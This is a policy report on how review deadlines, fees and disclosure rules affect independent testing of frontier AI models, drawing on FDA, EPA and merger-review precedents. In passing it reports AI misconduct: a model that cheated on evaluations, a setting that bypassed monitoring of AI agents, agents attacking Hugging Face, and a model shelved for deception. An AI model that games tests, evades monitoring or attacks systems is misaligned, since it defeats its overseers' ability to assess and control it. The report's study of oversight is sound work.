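AI evaluators already rely heavily on developers. When METR had ten business days to review Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, it worked mainly from information that Anthropic supplied. This dependence gives a developer influence only if the developer's account is slanted and the evaluator doesn't notice, and there is no public evidence that this happened.

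A developer can also influence a review much earlier, when the government is deciding how to test. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a law that would require CAISI to evaluate the most powerful models before release. Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that CAISI couldn't block a release under this plan, and that a developer could release its model if CAISI missed its deadline. CAISI would also develop some of its test methods with the companies it would test.

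Khan concludes that such a review would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity. A developer that wanted an easy review could lobby Congress to keep the agency small and then wait for the deadline, without having to win over any testers. OpenAI asks for a stronger CAISI in its plan, so it doesn't seem to want this, but another company might.

The government has a reason to work with developers on test methods, since developers have the models and much of the expertise. Khan argues that the government could acquire both and run the tests itself. She thinks that could be faster and more independent than building a new industry of private assessors, since there are only about five leading developers.

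### What drug companies' fees buy

Drug companies have paid part of the cost of American drug reviews since 1992. Industry's share of the FDA's budgets for reviewing brand-name and generic drugs rose from 27% in 1993 to 75% in 2017, according to *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise*. *Characterizing public participation in Prescription Drug User Fee Act reauthorization, 2010–2021* (Ziaks, Koda and colleagues, 2026) reports that industry fees made up over 70% of the agency's total budget for human drugs in fiscal year 2025.

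Congress has to renew the fees every five years. Before each renewal, the FDA and the industry negotiate in private and agree on a letter of commitments that includes targets for how fast the agency will review drugs. Companies therefore help set the deadlines for their own products, which gives them real influence over the timetable but not over any particular drug.

The public has much less say. The law requires the FDA to hold separate meetings with patients, consumers and others during the negotiations, but Ziaks and colleagues found that these work mainly as listening sessions. At the meetings for the 2023–2027 agreement, 45 of 54 participants had ties to the drug industry. Many were patient groups, which may have their own reasons to want quick approvals, so their ties don't show that companies decided what they said.

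Speed came up at eight of the ten meetings for the 2013–2017 agreement but at only one of the six for 2023–2027. Staffing came up at one of the ten earlier meetings and four of the six later ones. The minutes are brief, but they suggest that participants had come to worry less about delay and more about staffing.

It is harder to show that the fees change drug decisions. A refusal meets the review target as well as an approval does, so the fees reward a quick answer, not necessarily a favourable one. Approvals do cluster before deadlines, but that could happen because officials are rushed, even if they have no wish to please the industry.

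Some of the best-known evidence of capture at the FDA has little to do with deadlines. Officials seem to have worked with Biogen on a plan to approve its Alzheimer's drug, aducanumab, on the grounds that it reduced plaques in the brain, although the agency's expert advisers had been told otherwise. *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency* describes this case but argues that capture only partly describes how the FDA and the industry deal with each other. In another study, 15 of 55 FDA reviewers of cancer and blood drugs later took jobs or consulting work in the industry, but they could have had the same prospects without deadlines.

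An older survey by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, found that 18.4% of responding FDA scientists had been pressured to leave out or change technical information for non-scientific reasons. *U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, an article for emergency doctors, links this to political pressure from lobbying. But the pressure could have come from managers in a hurry, and scientists with a complaint may have been more likely to reply.

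A fee that one applicant pays to speed up its own review would put more direct pressure on an agency, because the agency would want to keep that applicant as a customer. The agency would also have a reason to leave the ordinary queue slow, since applicants wouldn't pay to skip a short one. If CAISI sold faster testing, it could use the money to hire more testers, but the richest developers would probably be tested first.

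### Pressure on chemical reviewers

In 2016, Congress required a full review of every new chemical, but EPA staff still had only 90 days for each one and got no extra colleagues, according to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *Report of Investigation* (2024). One witness called the deadline "ridiculous". As the backlog grew, the agency's leaders pressed managers to clear it, and one person described them as "pushing us like animals in a farm".

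Most of this pressure fell on the scientists who assessed risks to human health, because their work took the longest and caused the most disagreement. A political appointee complained that some of them were slow. Leaders also thought they were too "conservative", meaning too ready to see a danger.

Companies could make a case last longer. EPA tells a company its tentative conclusion and then has to consider anything the company sends in reply, no matter how late. The average case went through two or three such rounds. Witnesses told the inspector general that cases took longer when the company disagreed with the assessment and finished sooner when the scientist found fewer hazards. A manager with a backlog to clear therefore has a reason to want the same result as the company, even if the company hasn't asked for it.

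A companion *Report of Investigation* (2024) describes a scientist who concluded that a new chemical could harm reproduction. The scientist had set aside a test of a similar chemical because the animals received it in peanut oil, which might have hidden the harm. The company objected in February 2020. In August a senior EPA science adviser told the company that the agency would drop the reproductive warning, and the final assessment used the peanut-oil test.

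The scientist may already have been losing the argument when the company objected, which would make the company's influence smaller than it looks. EPA's deputy director for the programme had criticised the scientist's choice of study before the company objected, and the adviser testified that he disagreed with the scientist about the peanut oil. The inspector general investigated whether managers had retaliated, not who was right about the chemical. The case also took more than a year, so the 90-day limit didn't force anyone to settle it.

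The evidence that managers punished disagreement is stronger. The EPA Office of Inspector General found that one scientist had received a lower performance rating and lost an award in retaliation for scientific disagreements. Colleagues at a meeting seem to have agreed with that scientist in another dispute, about harm to a fetus. The science adviser then suggested letting the scientist write up the assessment to "build the record" of the scientist's performance.

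In the peanut-oil scientist's case, the inspector general found that a low rating and a transfer were retaliation. A manager replied that the rating had reflected, among other things, how well the scientist met deadlines. Any employer may reasonably consider that, but when careful work takes longer, a manager can give a cautious scientist a low rating for being slow without mentioning the disagreement.

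Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER), which represented three of the EPA scientists, said they had protested against "watering down risk assessments" (PEER, *EPA Scientists Punished for Identifying Chemical Risks*, 2024). The scientists said that managers had encouraged them to delete evidence of cancer, miscarriage and other harms, and had sometimes deleted it themselves (Lerner, *EPA Scientists Said They Were Pressured to Downplay Harms From Chemicals*, 2024).

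E&E News' *Watchdog slams EPA for retaliation on chemical reviews* reports that industry groups complain the backlog of reviews has slowed progress on technologies such as electric vehicles and semiconductors. These groups have a legitimate interest in getting an answer. EPA missed its deadline in most cases, so the pressure on reviewers came from the backlog and from leaders who wanted it cleared. Hiring more scientists might have protected the reviewers' judgement as much as giving them more time.

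American AI testers don't have to reach a decision, so they have less reason to fear a backlog. But if Congress let them block a model, the developer could dispute each finding, and managers might start to prefer testers who found fewer problems.

### Delay as a favour or a weapon

A firm deadline can also protect a reviewer from capture, because it leaves officials less to bargain with. Without one, they can delay a product until its owner makes a concession or move a friendly company to the front of the queue.

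Established companies can also gain from a rival's delay, as some chemical manufacturers told government auditors. A company may be able to prolong a competitor's review just by suggesting another safety question to the reviewer. This tactic is hard to spot because the question may be a good one.

The American government's treatment of Anthropic in June 2026 shows why people worry about developers' influence over their reviewers. After the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, it negotiated with the company for 18 days "outside of public view", according to a U.S. Senate (2026) letter from five Democratic senators. The department let a group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the remaining restrictions four days later. Also on 26 June, OpenAI limited public access to GPT-5.6 after discussions with the administration.

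Neither negotiation had a fixed time limit, and there was no published standard for when a restriction should end, so outsiders can't check whether the two companies got the same treatment. This doesn't show that anyone traded favours, and quick private talks may be sensible when a model has a security flaw.

In a letter dated 3 August, the senators asked nine questions about how the administration decides such cases. They wanted to know what evidence a company could offer in its defence, how officials would treat similar models consistently, and whether independent experts could take part in testing. They also asked about the legal basis for any model changes that officials had requested while raising the possibility of an export control.

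Allen (2026), writing for the advocacy group Protect Democracy in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, is more suspicious, arguing that the administration has a history of pitting companies against one another for favourable treatment. The group is suing the government, so it is not neutral, but its concern applies to any administration with this much discretion.

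A deadline would limit only part of that discretion. Officials could still bargain over which models need a review and which companies become trusted partners. A maximum review period stops officials from dragging out the review of a company they dislike, but they can still rush the review of one they like. A minimum prevents rushing but not delay. Someone who worries mainly about favouritism should therefore want the same period for every developer, with published reasons for any exception.

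### A framework the public can't read

The administration says it finished the voluntary review framework under Executive Order 14409 by 1 August. Two days later, the White House wouldn't disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

On 4 August officials met more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft, to go over the framework. Only the companies at the meeting would learn the details, according to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The participants were still discussing whether they needed another meeting to settle the details, so the companies may have been able to change the framework as well as read it.

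The White House largely left smaller and open-source developers out of these previews. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that more than 25 organisations from the left and the right asked it in September to publish the framework's text. They argue that secrecy helps the biggest companies, which know the rules, while everyone else has to guess. A small developer can't plan a release around a review if it doesn't know what would trigger one.

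*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that the framework would exempt open models. The exemption weakens this complaint, because developers of those models have less need to know rules that don't apply to them. But companies might also lobby for such an exemption, and Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, which all support open models, were at the meeting. Without the earlier drafts, outsiders can't tell whether these companies influenced the decision.

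Protect Democracy sued for the documents on 1 September. On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office, withheld all 30 records it had found (60 pages), according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The records include the seven-page framework. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the refusal came despite a September agreement with the group.

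Some secrecy is reasonable, because a developer that knew the exact tests could train its model to pass them, and an attacker could learn what the government wasn't checking. But the government could publish the length of the review, what starts it and who qualifies as a trusted partner without revealing any test. A seven-page document probably doesn't contain much technical detail anyway.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) also objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard for a "covered" model and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch a mistake. A developer that wanted its model left out would have to persuade only one office. But the NSA doesn't depend on AI companies for its budget, so it may be harder to influence than a small evaluator.

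The federation wants government-funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to act as independent assessors. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't rely on money from developers. The federation acknowledges that adding another assessor would take more time. But the order sets no deadline for deciding whether a model is covered, so this check wouldn't have to use any of the 30 days for testing.

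### Evaluators who need to be invited back

An outside evaluator can't test an unreleased model without its developer's permission. Even a government body can lose that permission, as Britain's AI Security Institute did when Anthropic decided not to submit its latest model. A short review makes the evaluator more dependent on the developer, because the evaluator needs quick answers and may have to ask for extra days.

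There is little sign so far that any influence developers have over METR has softened its published findings. METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated too often to be measured reliably. It also reported that a single setting could bypass Anthropic's monitoring of its AI agents, and it still got access to later Anthropic models. These examples are reassuring but incomplete evidence, because nobody outside METR would know if it had toned down a criticism or decided not to request a test.

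Evaluators also depend on the developer's employees to tell them where to look. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak said the reason given was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face. According to Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, and he received no further details.

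OpenAI disputes the researchers' account. It said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It didn't say what the violations were. According to the researchers' letter, Balesni, who was working with other companies on keeping AI systems monitorable, had removed sensitive details before sharing material.

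The public evidence isn't enough to tell who is right. A company may have good reason to fire someone who mishandles secrets, even if that person's job is to talk to evaluators. But the researchers feared that the way OpenAI had discussed their dismissals would discourage open disagreement about safety. If employees start consulting a lawyer before answering each question, an evaluator with a two-week deadline could spend much of that time waiting for answers.

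### The FRONTIER Act's rules for verifiers

The FRONTIER Act, the U.S. House bill that would require the largest developers to use licensed private verifiers, addresses several of these problems. A verifier would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry, report its sources of funding, and check its staff and leaders for conflicts of interest. The Commerce Department would have to revoke the licence if a later change compromised that independence.

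Verifiers would have a legal right to see unredacted documents, interview staff and examine systems. A developer that refused could be fined up to $1 million a day. Verifiers would therefore have less need to stay on good terms with a developer. They would have to describe any important limits on their access in their reports, and send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't use an advance copy of the final version to press for changes.

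A verifier would also risk its licence if a model it had verified proved inadequately protected. It could keep the licence by showing that it had found the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This gives verifiers a strong incentive to report problems, and might lead them to report too many. The licence would matter more because the bill protects verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophic harm, except for deaths or serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct.

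The weak point is that each developer would hire and pay its own verifier. Only a few companies are large enough to need one, so losing a single client could seriously hurt a verifier's business. The bill bans result-based pay and financial ties for the separate auditors who check each year whether a developer follows its own safety rules, but it leaves the details of the conflict-of-interest rules for licensed verifiers to the Commerce Department. Government auditors would report every year on whether the verifiers were independent enough, but those reports wouldn't fix any problems they found.

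Verifiers would have to report at least every six months but could otherwise choose how often, so they would rarely have to rush an assessment. The bill's short deadlines for them start only after they have reached a conclusion or received a developer's reply. For example, they would have 72 hours to alert the government after finding an imminent catastrophic risk, which should be easy because the testing would already be done. Judging a developer's response to their recommendations within seven days could be harder. That is enough time to read what the developer has done or promises to do, but probably not to test whether it works.

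## How do deadlines change what developers disclose?

A deadline can give a developer a reason to send its reviewers too little information, or more than they can read. No study has tested whether AI developers do this. The closest evidence comes from drug, chemical and merger review, and from the safety reports that AI companies publish when they release a model. In 2025, before American law required these reports, some were late, short on detail or missing.

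### Filing too little or too much

If the review period starts when the developer submits its documents, a developer that wants a light review can make testers spend part of that period sorting through them. It can submit the documents before it has finished its own tests, so that testers spend the first week finding out what is missing. Or it can send everything it has, leaving a worrying result buried in thousands of pages.

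These tactics work only if an unfinished review helps the developer. If the law treated a missed deadline as a refusal, a developer that filed too little might have to wait longer or start again. Under Executive Order 14409, it can release its model once the 30 days are over, so it risks little by submitting an incomplete filing, except the goodwill of a government that also buys AI systems.

If the clock starts only after a completeness check, the developer has an incentive to submit a full file on the first day. But the reviewer can delay the start by asking for more information, as California cities have done with housing applications. A completeness check also does little to limit excess paperwork. An official can confirm that a file has a chapter on biological weapons without learning its findings.

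### A ten-day answer in a 30-day review

Suppose testers have 30 days with a model. On day 10 they ask the developer a question about the model's training, and the answer takes ten days. The table shows what happens if the clock keeps running and if it stops until the answer arrives. The last two rows show the effect of a faster answer.

| | Clock keeps running | Clock stops |
|---|---|---|
| Days left to use the answer | 10 | 20 |
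| Review ends | Day 30 | Day 40 |
| Days left if the answer takes two days | 18 | 20 |
| Review ends if the answer takes two days | Day 30 | Day 32 |

If the developer takes ten days to answer and the answer leads to a 15-day experiment, the testers can finish it only if the clock stops while they wait. Stopping the clock also gives the developer a reason to reply quickly, because each day of waiting then postpones the release by a day. If the clock keeps running, a slow answer leaves the testers less time and doesn't hurt the developer.

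But stopping the clock while a developer answers questions gives testers an incentive to ask questions they don't need. If an answer takes 10 days, they can continue other tests while they wait and get 40 days of work under a 30-day limit. Five such questions would make the review last 80 days if asked one after another, but 40 if asked together.

Waits like this do happen, as METR found during its review of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

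### How other reviewers deal with incomplete files

The FDA has 60 days to refuse to accept a drug application that is too incomplete to review. For a drug with a new active ingredient, the ten-month target for a standard review starts only after those 60 days. A company that files too early therefore risks losing two months and having to apply again.

If a company submits a major amendment during the review, such as a large new study, the FDA can extend its target date by three months. Companies therefore gain much less by withholding a difficult analysis until the end. But the rule may discourage honesty, because a company that finds a problem in the ninth month knows that reporting it could delay approval. An AI developer that discovered a jailbreak in the last week of a review would face the same choice between reporting it and avoiding a delay.

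EPA's 90-day review of a new chemical doesn't start until the company's notice is complete. The agency normally has 30 days to declare a notice incomplete, but it can do so later if new information shows that something was missing from the start. Companies don't have to run new tests before they file, however, so a complete notice can contain very little information about the chemical's dangers. A rule that made AI developers submit all their test results would have the same weakness, since a developer that had run few tests could comply by submitting very little.

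American merger regulators tried to get more information at the start of their initial 30-day review. In February 2025 the FTC began requiring a much longer notification form. Companies had to write new descriptions of their deals and hand over more internal documents. The law firm Katten calls the change the most significant revision of the process in nearly four decades.

The form lasted about a year. A federal judge in Texas struck it down on 12 February 2026, according to another law firm, Reed Smith. Squire Patton Boggs reported that the judge found the FTC had exceeded its legal authority in adopting key parts of the form. On 19 March an appeals court refused to keep it in force while the FTC appealed, so the old form returned. The FTC still accepts the new, longer form from companies that choose to use it.

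The dispute matters for AI because a completeness check depends on the reviewer's right to define a complete file, and testers under a voluntary order have no such right. The extra work of a long form is easier to justify for AI, though, because a government would ask for a full file on only a handful of models. The merger form made thousands of companies do extra work to help regulators find a few bad deals.

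Law360's *DOJ Looks To Streamline Some Merger Reviews* describes the US Justice Department's new model timing agreement, a contract in which merging companies and the department set the schedule of an investigation. The department says the agreement will help its staff focus on key issues early.

### When there is too much to read

Wendy Wagner, an American law professor, argued in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010) that companies can gain control of a regulator by giving it too much information. American agencies have to consider what people send them, and may lose in court if they overlook something important, but the people who write to them don't have to be brief. A company with a large staff can keep sending technical material until officials, and any public-interest group following the case, can no longer keep up. Wagner calls this "information capture".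 The company doesn't need to hide anything or even intend the result, since its lawyers have good reason to put every argument on the record.

EPA's chemical reviewers work under similar conditions, because they must consider whatever a company sends, no matter how late. American AI testers, by contrast, can ignore a document that doesn't help them, and AI agents can read the rest. But an agent may miss an important page, as Anthropic's did in July when it overlooked a set of transcripts.

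### What California and New York require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets deadlines for publishing information about AI models but provides no period for reviewing it. New York's RAISE Act does much the same. Its amended version takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Both states impose their most extensive duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

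The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires these developers to publish a report on each new frontier model "before, or concurrently with" its release. The report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same words. A company can comply by posting the report at launch, which leaves outsiders no time to read it before customers get the model.

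The table compares the main deadlines. The California figures for incidents and penalties come from the National Law Review.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Report on a new model | By release | By release |
| Changed safety framework, with reasons | Within 30 days | Within 30 days |
| Summary of risks from the company's own use of its models | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the state agrees to |
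| Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The report that New York requires may be due before a model's public launch. The RAISE Act counts a model as deployed once the developer lets a third party use it, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. If a developer gave "trusted partners" its model to help them strengthen their defences, the report would probably be due then. Outsiders could then have several weeks to study the report before the launch.

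Neither law asks for much detail. Both require summaries, and California says developers are "encouraged, but not required" to match the industry's best practice.

### Late, thin and missing reports

Fortune (2025) reported that Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a system card, which critics said broke promises Google had made to the US government and at an international summit. When the card appeared, an AI governance expert called it meagre. Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as short. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model", according to Fortune. In July, xAI released Grok 4 without publishing any account of its safety tests, and didn't answer when Fortune (2025) asked whether a card existed.

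In these cases, the companies were bound only by voluntary commitments. Since SB 53 took effect, the best-known disputes have been about what a report should cover. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own safety framework required. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI called that reading wrong but admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", and said it had tried to clarify the point in the safety report released with the model. Because the report was due only at release, OpenAI could explain what its rule meant on the same day it applied it.

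A month later OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and the more expensive GPT-5.4 Pro, with a system card that covered only Thinking. Parv Mahajan and a co-author objected in *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* (2026), then added a correction. Pro is probably the same model with extra software that runs it several times and picks the best answer, and OpenAI had treated earlier Pro versions similarly.

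The correction weakens their complaint but doesn't remove it. OpenAI had tested the Pro version of GPT-5 separately on biology because the extra computing power might raise its scores. SB 53 requires a report on a "substantially modified" model, but lets large developers describe in their own frameworks how they decide what qualifies. A company in a hurry therefore has some leeway to decide that a report isn't required.

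The gap is wider for AI agents built on models. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* describes an index of 30 leading agents, only four of which had their own system cards.

### How good are the reports?

The most careful scoring covers three reports from spring 2025. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) compared the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM, a checklist for describing tests of chemical and biological danger. They scored each test separately and sent their judgements to the companies for comment. The best-described test in each report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for o3, 11 of 23 for Opus 4 and 5 of 19 for Gemini.

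Every report missed the same seven criteria. For example, none specified what result would have proved its conclusions wrong. These were among the most detailed reports of their time, so others in the industry were probably worse. But STREAM didn't exist when the companies wrote them, and a company that had seen the checklist could easily have filled some of the gaps.

Missing detail can change what a reader concludes. In the o3 report, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test, which suggested no progress. But OpenAI had used an easier version with one correct answer per question. When the test's makers used their recommended version, which requires a model to find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. They published that recommendation only after OpenAI's report came out, so OpenAI was not trying to hide the improvement.

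Deadlines may be part of the reason for such gaps. In *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), McCaslin and colleagues explain that developers write these reports on aggressive commercial timelines and that time pressure makes errors more likely, though they don't measure how much. The paper's criteria include reporting how long the developer allowed for interpreting its results before release. If more companies reported this, researchers could check whether rushed reports are less detailed.

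Broader scores are harder to interpret. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) used AI to check how complete the documentation was for 50 models. It gave xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic about 80%, while most providers scored below 60%. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), graded by seven experts, gave xAI a D- for risk assessment and a D for sharing information, and gave Anthropic a C+ and a B+. The two projects looked at different things several months apart, but their results show that a company can fill in most of the expected headings without convincing experts that it tested well. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) warns that developers may present a high completeness score as proof of good testing. A government would encourage this if it started its review clock when a developer's documentation passed a completeness check.

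### Checking what developers publish

SB 53 follows an approach described in *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies check what they say. Singer and colleagues think California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure officials hear enough about serious incidents. One contributor to the report has since joined the state office that receives the companies' confidential summaries, and another has joined Anthropic.

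The law bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer may remove trade secrets or dangerous details from a published report, but must explain why and keep the full version for five years. An investigator could therefore compare the two versions, which would reveal a dishonest summary but not a weak test that the developer had described accurately.

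Outside evaluators could look for weak tests. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that California's legislators added a requirement for developers to hire an outside evaluator in July 2025 but later removed it, and that New York's legislators removed a similar requirement after fierce opposition. On outside evaluation, both states now ask developers only to disclose how much outsiders were involved. Illinois has approved a bill that requires outside evaluation.

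Another gap in the 30-day rule for changed safety frameworks is that a company must justify a change but doesn't have to list everything it changed. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of companies' frameworks with the companies' own accounts of what was new. On a strict test, those accounts missed 64% of the important changes. They missed 30% on a lenient test, which gave credit for mentioning the right topic without specifying whether the commitment had become stronger or weaker. On the strict test, the accounts missed 70% of weakened commitments and 52% of strengthened ones.

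The exact percentages are uncertain because an AI system did the first round of coding and Zhu, who designed the test, decided the doubtful cases. The study also can't show that anyone left out bad news on purpose. Anthropic lets readers check changes to its main safety policy by publishing a copy with every edit marked. It also lists its changes to a separate document, written to comply with the new laws, but it has withdrawn the three earlier versions, so readers can't check that list.

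### Confidential and public reports

A developer can tell a government things that it couldn't safely publish, such as how to get around a safeguard. But if only a few officials see a report, a mistake in it may go unnoticed. In California and New York, the report on a new model is public, while summaries of the risks from a company's own use of its models go to the state. New York exempts those summaries and reports of safety incidents from its public records law. From 2028, it will publish anonymised information about the incidents once a year.

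*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) argues that developers have only weak incentives to mislead in reports on their internal use of models, because their published frameworks create a written record that regulators can later use against them. This argument depends on someone comparing the reports with the frameworks. A small state office that received dozens of confidential summaries might not have the staff to do that, and outsiders couldn't because they wouldn't have access to the summaries.

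Outside evaluators also have to agree with the developer on what they may publish. Charnock and colleagues note that an exit clause, which lets the developer withdraw its consent, makes companies more willing to take part but also lets them suppress bad findings. Even without such a clause, an argument over what belongs in a summary can delay it, and if the release date is fixed, the developer can keep arguing until the model is out. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave up this advantage for METR's *Frontier Risk Report* by sharing confidential information without requiring METR to get their approval before publishing.

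### Do lawsuits make developers more guarded?

A written warning can become evidence against the company that received it. In November 2025 seven lawsuits alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic", according to MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025). The Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) cites criticism from OpenAI's safety researchers to argue that the company knew its product was dangerous. These are allegations, but they give company lawyers a reason to ask staff to write less or to discuss bad results by phone.

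A developer may decide that breaking a disclosure rule is cheaper than following it. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) makes this argument about training data, where an honest answer could expose a company to much larger penalties under copyright or privacy law. The same could be true of safety findings, since SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, while a published finding might help the victims of a disaster win far more in damages.

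Developers also have reasons to write things down. A company that can't show any tests looks careless in court. SB 53 also exempts statements about risk from its ban on misleading statements if they were reasonable and made in good faith, but it doesn't protect them against other claims. Developers do sometimes publish damaging results. OpenAI publicly blamed deception when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, though it is easier to be frank about a model that no customer has used.

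Nobody has measured which of these pressures is stronger in AI companies.

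## Which deadline rules lose the least scrutiny for the time they save?

In theory, the best rules seem to be giving testers access to a model during training and letting them extend a review when early results are worrying. Both add testing time without making most developers wait longer. Setting different deadlines for different kinds of model helps less than one might expect. A quick review backed by a power to withdraw the model saves the most time, but officials can use that power only after a dangerous model is in use.

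No government has tested these rules against each other, so the comparison relies on hypothetical examples, experience in other fields and a few AI cases from 2026.

| Rule | Benefit | Likely abuse | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadlines of different length by risk | More days for the models that need them | Developers argue their way into the quick class | Calculation; classes of environmental review |
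| Extension with published reasons | Extra days go to suspicious models | Reviewers extend routinely, with stock reasons | Calculation; American agency records |
| Stopping the clock for missing evidence | Slow answers don't use up testing time | Reviewers ask questions they don't need | Rules and disputes in other fields |
| Access during training | Testers prepare without delaying the release | Developers supply an unrepresentative version | A few reviews by METR and AISI |
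| Staged release with checks between stages | Fewer people use the model while testing continues | The first stage grows until it is a public launch | AI cases from June 2026 |
| Short deadline plus power to withdraw | Earliest launch | Officials withdraw a model on thin evidence, or hesitate because it is popular | One AI case; merger review |

### Longer reviews for complex models

Whether reviewers should spend more time on complicated models depends on how dangerous those models are and how slow they are to test.

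Suppose half of all models are simple and half are complex. As in the earlier example, testers have a constant chance of finding a flaw each day, but finding it takes ten working days on average in a simple model and 40 in a complex one. Testers could spend 21 working days on every model, or ten on each simple model and 32 on each complex one. Both plans take the same time overall.

| | 21 days for all | 10 days for simple, 32 for complex |
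|---|---|---|
| Chance of finding a flaw in a flawed simple model | 88% | 63% |
| Chance of finding a flaw in a flawed complex model | 41% | 55% |
| Share of all models released with a flaw, if 10% of each kind are flawed | 3.6% | 4.1% |
| Share of all models released with a flaw, if 2% of simple and 18% of complex models are flawed | 5.4% | 4.4% |

If simple and complex models are equally likely to be flawed, the single deadline works better. Moving 11 days of review from a simple model to a complex one lowers the chance of finding a flaw in the simple model by 25 percentage points and raises it by only 14 for the complex one, because each day of review is less likely to find a flaw in a complex model. The best split of 42 days between one model of each kind would be almost even, with 19 or 20 days for the simple one.

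The split works better when complex models are more than about 1.7 times as likely to be flawed as other models, or when their flaws do more than 1.7 times as much harm. That may well be true of the most capable models, but nobody has measured it.

Someone also has to classify each model before testing it. American environmental law sorts projects by likely harm and gives the more harmful ones a longer deadline, and people often dispute the classification. San Francisco's supervisors, for example, held up the Stevenson Street homes by demanding more study. The FDA does the opposite, setting a shorter deadline for the drugs patients need most, even though they tend to carry more risk. AI reviewers would face arguments for both a longer and a shorter deadline for the same model, since a model that is good at finding security holes is dangerous in an attacker's hands and urgently useful to defenders.

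OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for a federal law would set thresholds for when a new model version needs another evaluation. Updates below the thresholds would in effect have a review period of zero days. This would free testers for bigger changes, but a developer could divide a large improvement into several updates, each too small to need a review. Reviewers could prevent this by comparing each update with the last version they tested rather than the last version released.

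### Extensions and pauses

An extension lets reviewers see some evidence before deciding which models need more time. Suppose testers take 20 working days on average to find the flaw in any flawed model. After a few days, one model in five looks suspicious and has a 30% chance of being flawed. The rest have a 5% chance.

If every review lasts 21 days, 3.5% of all models go out with a flaw. If testers extend the suspicious reviews to 47 days, 2.0% do, and the average review lasts 26 days. Giving every model 26 days would take the same time overall, but 2.7% would go out with a flaw. If testers extended one review in five at random, 3.0% would. Extensions therefore work better than a slightly longer deadline for everyone only if testers use them for models that are more likely to be flawed.

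Publishing the reasons helps outsiders check this, although testers might have to share the details of a flaw only with the developer. Published reasons can also be uninformative. The Army Corps of Engineers used the same sentence about workload to explain 15 late environmental assessments.

An extension also needs legal force. It would have none under Executive Order 14409 or OpenAI's blueprint, because both let the developer release its model when time runs out. Khan suggests replacing the blueprint's default with a time-limited extension, since CAISI is most likely to run late when it is overloaded.

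Khan's extension would help an overloaded agency, while the one in the example is for models that raise suspicion. Both can be justified, because a model that has barely been tested is also a poor candidate for release. But if overload became a standard excuse, a government could understaff its reviewers and leave developers waiting. A rule could limit this by allowing a single extension of fixed length for overload, and a longer one only if testers could point to a worrying result.

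Stopping the clock while a developer answers a question keeps slow answers from using up testing time, but it tempts reviewers to ask more questions. A grace period would discourage both slow answers and extra questions. If the clock stopped only after a question had gone unanswered for two days, a developer that always replied within two days would not delay its release, however many questions it got. A developer that took ten days to answer a question would delay its release by eight days.

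Disputes over such pauses are well documented, as with housing permits and water certificates, but there is no evidence comparing the quality of reviews with and without pauses.

### Testing before the clock starts

Testers can use an early version of a model to write new tests, learn how it behaves and ask the developer about its training. Suppose they get 20 working days with it during training, and each is worth half a day with the final version because the model keeps changing. If they then have 21 days with the final version, the early access raises their chance of finding a flaw from 65% to 79% without delaying the release.

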